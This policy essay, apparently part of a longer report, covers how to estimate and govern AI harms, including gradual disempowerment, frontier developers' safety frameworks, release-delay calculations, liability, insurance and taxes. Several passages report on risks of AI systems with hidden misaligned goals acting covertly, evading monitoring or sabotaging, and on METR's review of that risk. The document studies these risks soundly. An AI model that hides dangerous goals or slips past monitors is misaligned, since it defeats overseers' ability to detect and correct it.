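Irreversible harm can begin without a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any hostile AI.

The argument is that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, institutions can neglect people with less risk to themselves. For instance, a government that collects its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to fear a strike. Those companies could then use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. Each step might still look sensible, because a firm or ministry that refused to use AI would fall behind its rivals.

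There are serious objections to such accounts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by provoking a political backlash or reducing the spending that pays for new models. People might also keep control through votes and property, and use AI to defend their interests. Delegation alone is not a loss of influence, since people already leave many decisions to doctors and central banks and can replace them.

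The objections show that the outcome is far from certain, but they don't rule it out. Votes protect people only while officials have to obey the result, and a backlash works only if it comes early enough. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but don't provide enough evidence to estimate its probability.

The public's loss of influence is the hardest diffuse and delayed harm to count. It has no single victim or date, and GDP could rise throughout. One more AI release would add almost nothing to the loss, even if all releases together caused it. Willingness to pay would also fail as a measure, because people who lost their incomes could pay less to get their influence back, so the estimated harm would shrink as the real harm grew. The public could still ban lead products once researchers had found the damage, but this harm would include losing the ability to impose such a ban.

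An account can instead track warning signs that have no obvious dollar value, such as the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages, the number of important decisions that officials can no longer check, and how often people succeed in overruling an AI system.

### Inside the total, on a separate line, or as a limit

Suppose a release would bring $50 billion of benefits and $10 billion of ordinary harm. A 1 in a million chance of killing all Americans would add $3.4 billion of expected harm, and the release would still look worthwhile. At 1 in 10,000, the added harm would be $340 billion and the release would look terrible. Total expected harm equals the benefits when the chance is about 1 in 85,000.

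| Way of reporting | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the total | Makes the tradeoff explicit | An unsupported probability decides the result |
| Separate line | Keeps measured harms visible | Readers may ignore it |
| Limit that no benefit can offset | Prevents large profits from justifying extreme risk | Someone must choose the limit and show that the release meets it |

A separate line is the best default. It could give the range of probabilities that experts defend, their reasons for disagreeing, and the probability at which the decision changes, 1 in 85,000. Insurers could help with less extreme disasters. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. These prices would show how insurers view a scenario,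 though no insurer could pay claims after extinction.

A limit makes more sense for steps that nobody can undo, and some companies' policies already contain such limits. The limit has to cover accumulated risk, because 100 releases that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction have a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions a proposal for a monthly ceiling on risk. A ceiling of 0.1 percent a month would still permit about 1.2 percent a year.

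Gan's own model avoids assigning a value to extinction. It caps how much service customers can lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed for the sake of safety, then searches for the policy with the lowest probability of catastrophe within those caps. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability from 25 to 14 percent, or from 75 to 51 percent if the danger starts out higher. These probabilities are assumptions, but in both cases the same policy comes within one percentage point of the best one tested, so a regulator could choose it without first settling which probability is right.

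## Using harm estimates in release decisions

Frontier AI companies already base release decisions partly on whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Their policies, and the laws derived from them, place much less emphasis on slower harms that spread across a whole population.

### What current policies and laws cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with harmful goals, and AI that automates AI research. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. These reports do not accompany each release, but the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision. The company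 leaves other social harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), release depends on whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

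Slow harms often don't meet those criteria. Suppose a chatbot weakened the skills of 100 million users and cost each of them $2,000 in future earnings. The $200 billion total would be large enough for OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI also requires tests of a model's abilities that closely track the harm, and nobody has such a test for lost skills. California's SB 53 wouldn't cover the loss either, because no single incident caused it.

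OpenAI leaves persuasion out of this framework because it thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes harmful manipulation, but only where a model could change people's beliefs and behavior enough to cause harm on a severe scale.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to covering slow harms. It requires developers to assess four categories of risk and to look for others, including risks to public mental health. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the code and with SB 53, currently addresses only the four required categories. OpenAI is still working out how to assess manipulation risk and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

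| Policy or law | Main harms covered | What release depends on | Slow social harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Whether benefits justify the risks | Left to other policies |
| OpenAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Whether safeguards reduce the risk enough | Mostly excluded by the criteria |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, loss of control | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Manipulation on a severe scale |
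| EU code | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Possible, if the developer identifies them |
| California | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident | The developer's own published framework | Excluded |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California | The developer's own published framework | Excluded |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law, which relies on disclosure.

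GovAI, an AI governance research organization, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. This is why the gaps in the laws resemble those in the companies' policies.

Companies can also change their policies quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of the policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July.

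Both Anthropic and OpenAI have rules for cases where a rival already creates the same danger. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. When the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies on a comparison with rivals, its risk report must describe that comparison. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules help prevent abuse of the competitor baseline. Anthropic must also analyze benefits, but it is not required to subtract those that rivals would have supplied.

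### Two judgments about risk in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organizations were to use it to secure their own software as part of a program called Project Glasswing. In June, the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

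The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This lead supports the restriction, because criminals could not simply have switched to an equally capable model.

Anterola and colleagues estimate $18 billion to $68 billion of added cybercrime a year, which suggests that the two-month delay was worth roughly $3 billion to $11 billion, minus the harm attackers could have caused with weaker models such as GPT-5.5. A full comparison would also subtract the benefits the public lost during the delay and add the value of the selected organizations' repairs to flaws.

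The other judgment is how likely Anthropic's models are to cause a catastrophe themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases this judgment on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if something went wrong.

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld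 from the public version also led METR to think monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reasons matter as much as its conclusion, because a model's limited ability is only a temporary protection. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the product of three probabilities: that a model has dangerous goals (10 percent), that it could act on them unnoticed (1 percent), and that safeguards then fail (50 percent). The chance is then 0.05 percent. If the next model has a 20 percent chance of being able to act unnoticed, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 1 percent, even if its goals and the safeguards are no worse. An estimate that depends on limited ability should therefore expire when a more capable model arrives.

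### Five uses for an estimate

A regulator could set a ceiling on harm, such as $1 billion a year in expected losses from one release. This use of harm estimates requires the most precision. The worked example of a model that helps criminals break into companies gave a range of $22 million to $1.8 billion, which includes the ceiling, so the outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof. The model would fail if the developer had to show that harm is below the ceiling, but pass if the regulator had to show that harm is above it.

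A net-benefit test needs less precision about harm, because the result depends only on whether the benefits exceed it. If the benefits are worth $10 billion a year, the release passes with any harm estimate below that. But the test also needs an estimate of benefits, and developers have as much reason to exaggerate benefits as to understate harm.

In a staged release, the developer gives more people access to the model only when results meet conditions set beforehand. Suppose the developer will tolerate no more than 100 serious injuries among the first million users, or 1 in 10,000. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that limit, it would need a pilot with about 30,000 typical users and no such injuries. OpenAI already records foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, and it could publish these as triggers for restricting access.

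Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic may extend the model's November 2026 delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. A published measure of safety progress would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic had met its condition for ending the delay.

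The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, most of the value of one company's delay must come from what the company fixes or learns in the meantime.

An estimate can also help a developer choose between safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare figure for the computing power a safeguard needs, reporting that the company's expanded monitoring of models in training and testing uses roughly 20 percent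 as much as the work it monitors.

If that work costs $2 billion a year, monitoring adds $400 million. The monitoring would be worth buying if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 10 percent to less than 6 percent. The developer could then compare it with a cheaper system that covers only the riskiest work. OpenAI made such decisions under pressure in August, when it suspected that its Astra model had reached OpenAI's highest risk level for cybersecurity. It paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September and required stronger safeguards.

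For slow harms, the most practical use of a harm estimate is to design a monitoring plan. A developer that suspects its tutoring product weakens students' skills could give 10,000 users and a comparison group a test without AI every six months. It could commit in advance to switch the product from giving answers to giving hints if the users' scores fell 2 percent behind the comparison group's. The developer would need the estimate only to decide which harm to monitor and how large a change would justify action.

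### Whether to wait for a two-month trial

Suppose a new model has a fault with a 20 percent chance of causing $5 billion of harm, and the developer would find and fix it in a two-month trial. The model would bring $300 million of benefits a month. Delaying release for the trial would avoid $1 billion of expected harm and cost $600 million in lost benefits, a net gain of $400 million.

Rivals can change the answer. In general,

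Gain from waiting = pL(1 − h) − mB(1 − b)

where p is the chance of the harm, L its size, m the number of months and B the monthly benefit. The share of the harm that rivals would cause anyway is h, and the share of the benefits that they would supply is b.

| What rivals would do during the two months | Harm avoided by waiting | Benefits lost | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | $1 billion | $600 million | $400 million |
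| Cause 80% of the harm | $200 million | $600 million | −$400 million |
| Cause 80% of the harm and supply 80% of the benefits | $200 million | $120 million | $80 million |
| Supply 80% of the benefits without the fault | $1 billion | $120 million | $880 million |

If a developer subtracts the harm rivals would do but not the benefits they would supply, it concludes that it should release at once. When it subtracts both, waiting is better again. If h and b are equal, both sides of the comparison shrink in the same proportion, so rivals change the size of the gain but not the decision whether to wait.

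If a developer delays a release, rivals often supply unequal shares of the harm and the benefits that the model would have brought. They may supply most of the harm if it comes from a general ability, such as writing phishing emails. But if it comes from a defect in one product, such as a flaw that exposes private conversations, rivals may supply most of the benefits and none of the harm. Delay is worth the most in this second case, because users can get nearly the same service elsewhere.

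The first row assumes that the trial is certain to find the fault. If the trial had only a 50 percent chance of finding it, waiting would avoid $500 million of harm at a cost of $600 million, so immediate release would be better. Waiting is worthwhile only if the trial has more than a 60 percent chance of finding the fault. If the trial is certain to find it, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 12 percent.

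A limited release can be better than either choice. Suppose the developer immediately gives the model only to vetted customers, who account for a quarter of the benefits but a twentieth of the expected harm. Compared with a full release, society loses $450 million of benefits and avoids $950 million of harm, for a gain of $500 million.

### Why a developer's own accounts fall short

The developer might do the same calculation but count only its own gains and losses. If it earns $100 million of the $300 million in monthly benefits and expects to pay for 5 percent of the harm, waiting costs it $200 million and saves it $50 million. It would release the model without waiting, although society as a whole would gain $400 million from the delay.

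Choi's model of companies that use AI shows how such a gap affects both the spread of AI and spending on security. A company's profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is how widely the company uses AI, θ is how capable the AI is, and μ is how well the company has prepared for it. The term α²/2 is the cost of reorganizing work. The company spends d on security, and the chance of a break-in is α/(α + d), which rises with wider use and falls with security spending. A break-in causes damage λαθ, where λ is larger when the company has done less to limit what an intruder can reach. Damage grows with θ on the assumption that companies give more capable AI more access to their systems.

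When λθ is greater than 1, the most profitable choices are

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

d = α[√(λθ) − 1]

Suppose θ = 4, μ = 5 and a break-in has a λ of 4 for society, but customers and other outsiders bear three-quarters of the damage. The company then acts as though λ were 1.

| | Company counts only its own losses | Company counts all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI (α) | 6 | 2 |
| Security spending (d) | 6 | 6 |
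| Chance of a break-in | 50% | 25% |
| Company's gain before others' losses | 18 | 8 |
| Expected losses to others | 36 | 6 |
| Net gain to society | −18 | 2 |

The company spends the same amount on security in both cases but spreads it over three times as much AI. Its accounts show a gain of 18, while society loses 18. The accounts contain nothing false, but they leave out other people's losses.

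Better AI can widen the gap between how much AI a company uses and the level that is best for society. If θ rises from 2.25 to 4, the company's use of AI rises from 5.25 to 6, but the best level for society falls from 2.25 to 2. Companies could avoid this by giving AI only the access each task requires, so that more capable AI would not do more damage.

This example's numbers are invented, and the model covers companies that use AI, not those that develop it. But the same reasoning applies to a developer's release decision whenever most of the harm falls on people who cannot make the developer pay.

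### Taxes, liability, insurance and provisions

A tax can make a company pay for harm as it happens. Faivre and Cen say taxing AI could discourage harmful activity, compensate those who are harmed, and pay for oversight. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

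Companies respond differently depending on what is taxed. A tax on electricity use encourages efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages companies to forecast their needs accurately. It is harder to decide how much of a search engine's electricity use counts as AI, or whether the developer, the business using the model or the owner of the data center should pay. Companies may also pass the cost on to customers or move their computing to places with lower taxes.

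Pollution is the best candidate for a tax because its damage has been measured, but a single national rate would be crude. A tax set at Muller's average damage of $98 per megawatt-hour would exceed the damage in Oregon by $32 and fall short of it in Iowa by $54. It would also give companies no reason to choose Oregon over Iowa.

Liability makes the developer pay after harm occurs, so nobody has to predict the harm. It suits large losses with a clear cause, such as a break-in that investigators trace to one model. It works badly for diffuse harms because someone who loses $50 has little reason to sue, and US civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss.

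The "more likely than not" standard of causation can let a developer pay nothing for real harm. Suppose a chatbot raises users' risk of depression by half, a relative risk of 1.5. It is responsible for one-third of the cases among users, but any one user's depression was probably due to something else, so every lawsuit that relies on this evidence fails. If the relative risk were 3, the chatbot would be responsible for two-thirds of the cases, and every user with depression might win. Courts could instead award each user with depression a share of their loss equal to the fraction of cases attributable to the chatbot, though lawyers would dispute that fraction.

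Bankruptcy also limits liability. A developer with $1 billion of assets can pay for at most a fifth of a $5 billion loss. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that such firms have too little reason to take care.

Mandatory insurance would make more money available for compensation and give developers an earlier reason to improve safety. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, expected claims fall by $2.5 million a year, and a competitive insurer should lower the premium by at least roughly that amount. But liability insurance covers only what the developer may have to pay, so if lawsuits recover a tenth of the harm, premiums will reflect only that tenth.

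Insurers also depend on claims arriving separately. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital.

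Ioannou, writing for London Business School, proposes that companies set money aside for social harms as banks do for bad loans. A bank multiplies the amount it has lent by the chance of default and the share it expects to lose in a default. For $10 billion of loans, a 2 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss, it sets aside $80 million. By the same method, if an AI product has 100 million users and 0.1 percent of them each lose $5,000, the company would set aside $500 million.

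The comparison with banks is useful for slow harms because an AI company would set money aside before the damage became visible. But nobody knows what share of chatbot users suffer a loss, whereas banks have long records of defaults. Banks also set money aside for losses they must bear themselves, while an AI company has no obligation to cover losses that fall on others. Ioannou's proposal would therefore need a law that created this obligation.

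Such a law should not let the developer keep the money merely because no harm has been found, since that would reward it for not looking. An independent fund could hold the money and return it only after a well-designed study found little or no harm, which would give the developer a reason to share its data.

| Instrument | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Measured harm from an activity that is easy to count, such as electricity use | One rate ignores differences in harm |
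| Liability | Large losses that investigators can trace to one developer | Recovers little for diffuse or delayed harm |
| Insurance | Frequent, separate losses with good records | Covers only what courts would make the developer pay |
| Provisions | Slow harm that has not yet become visible | Little data for setting the amount |

### When governments change the official values

Taxes and official cost-benefit tests depend on values that a new government can change. The first Trump administration cut the US estimate of the damage from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide to between $1 and $7, mainly by counting only damage within the United States and using higher discount rates. The Biden administration returned to $51 in 2021, and EPA raised its own figure to $190 in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump's order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the group of agencies that set the common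 estimate. The White House budget office later told agencies to leave such estimates out of their analyses except where the law requires them.

Muller estimated that greenhouse gas emissions from US data centers cause $20.0 billion of damage, using a value of $190 a ton. The estimate would be $0.7 billion at $7 a ton and $0.1 billion at $1. Some of the increase to $190 reflected newer research on climate damage, but much of the variation comes from decisions about whose losses count and how to discount them.

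EPA's decision in January 2026 to stop pricing the health benefits of cleaner air affects the other $4.6 billion in Muller's total. An agency that followed both policies could not put a dollar figure on any of his $24.6 billion of damage, even though the data centers would pollute as much as before. If a government can drop the strongest estimates in an account of AI's harms this way, it could discard estimates of harm to skills or trust even more easily. A government hostile to AI companies could just as easily inflate them.

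Three precautions would limit the damage from political changes. Accounts should report tons, deaths and hours beside the dollar values, so that readers can recalculate any dollar figure that officials remove. They should also show results under several published values. An expert body should review the values on a fixed schedule, as the UK now plans to do for its discount rate. Writing a value into law would make it harder to manipulate, but errors in it would also be harder to correct.

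### Who should keep the accounts

Developers have the best data on harm and the strongest reason to understate it. Anthropic seeks outside reviewers with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. Its policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The company's trust can request a review at other times. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and calls the practice an experiment because no established organizations or procedures exist for it.

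METR's review shows what access can add, since its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came partly from examples that the public never saw.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw on business accounting to distinguish an audit, which checks results, from assurance, which also examines the process that produced them. Their method has outside assessors interview a range of people, from a system's managers to those it affects, score the process against a list of good practices, and recommend improvements. An assessor of harm estimates could similarly check who chose the baseline and whether the developer dropped inconvenient results.

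The evidence for Kim and colleagues' method is still limited. They tried it on a tool that labels business documents and another that allocates public housing help, then interviewed six experts. They did not test it on a frontier model or try to show that a better process leads to less harm.

Financial auditors who depend on a client's fees may avoid displeasing it, as the collapse of Enron in 2001 showed. A levy on all large developers could pay for AI assessors, so that they don't depend on fees from the developers they assess. This would serve the third purpose that Faivre and Cen give for an AI tax.

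In the best arrangement, developers would keep the logs and give assessors secure access to them. An independent body would choose the baseline and calculate the harm, using common values that the government sets openly. The developer or regulator would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to explain any decision that conflicted with the harm estimate. This would prevent any single party from changing both the evidence and the values used to price the harm, though it would not remove politics or error.

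### Delay and false precision

Critics could object that such accounting would slow useful technology. Patients who die because a useful medical model is still awaiting approval matter as much as those killed by a faulty model, but they are harder to identify. Officials may therefore worry more about approving a harmful model than about delaying a good one.

That is a serious objection to any account that lists only harms. The trial example partly addresses it by counting $600 million against the two-month wait. The same rule should apply to the accounting, so an analysis that delayed the release by a month would have to improve the decision by more than $300 million. Developers can avoid most of this cost by preparing the account during safety tests, with a deadline set in advance. Monitoring plans and many choices of safeguards need not delay a release.

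Another objection is that a dollar figure makes a guess look like a measurement. A company could promote a low estimate as proof of safety, and an opponent could quote the top of the range as a forecast. Publishing a range reduces this danger but does not remove it, since people often remember only one number.

However, as with the value of a life, a decision implies a figure even when nobody states one. Releasing the faulty model in the example implies a judgment that the chance of harm is below 12 percent. Experts whose estimates range from 15 to 40 percent can agree to wait without agreeing on the exact chance. If their estimates range from 2 to 40 percent, the account cannot settle the question, and whoever prepares it should say so plainly. The developer could still start with vetted customers, which would reduce both the harm from a mistaken release and the benefits lost to a mistaken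 delay.
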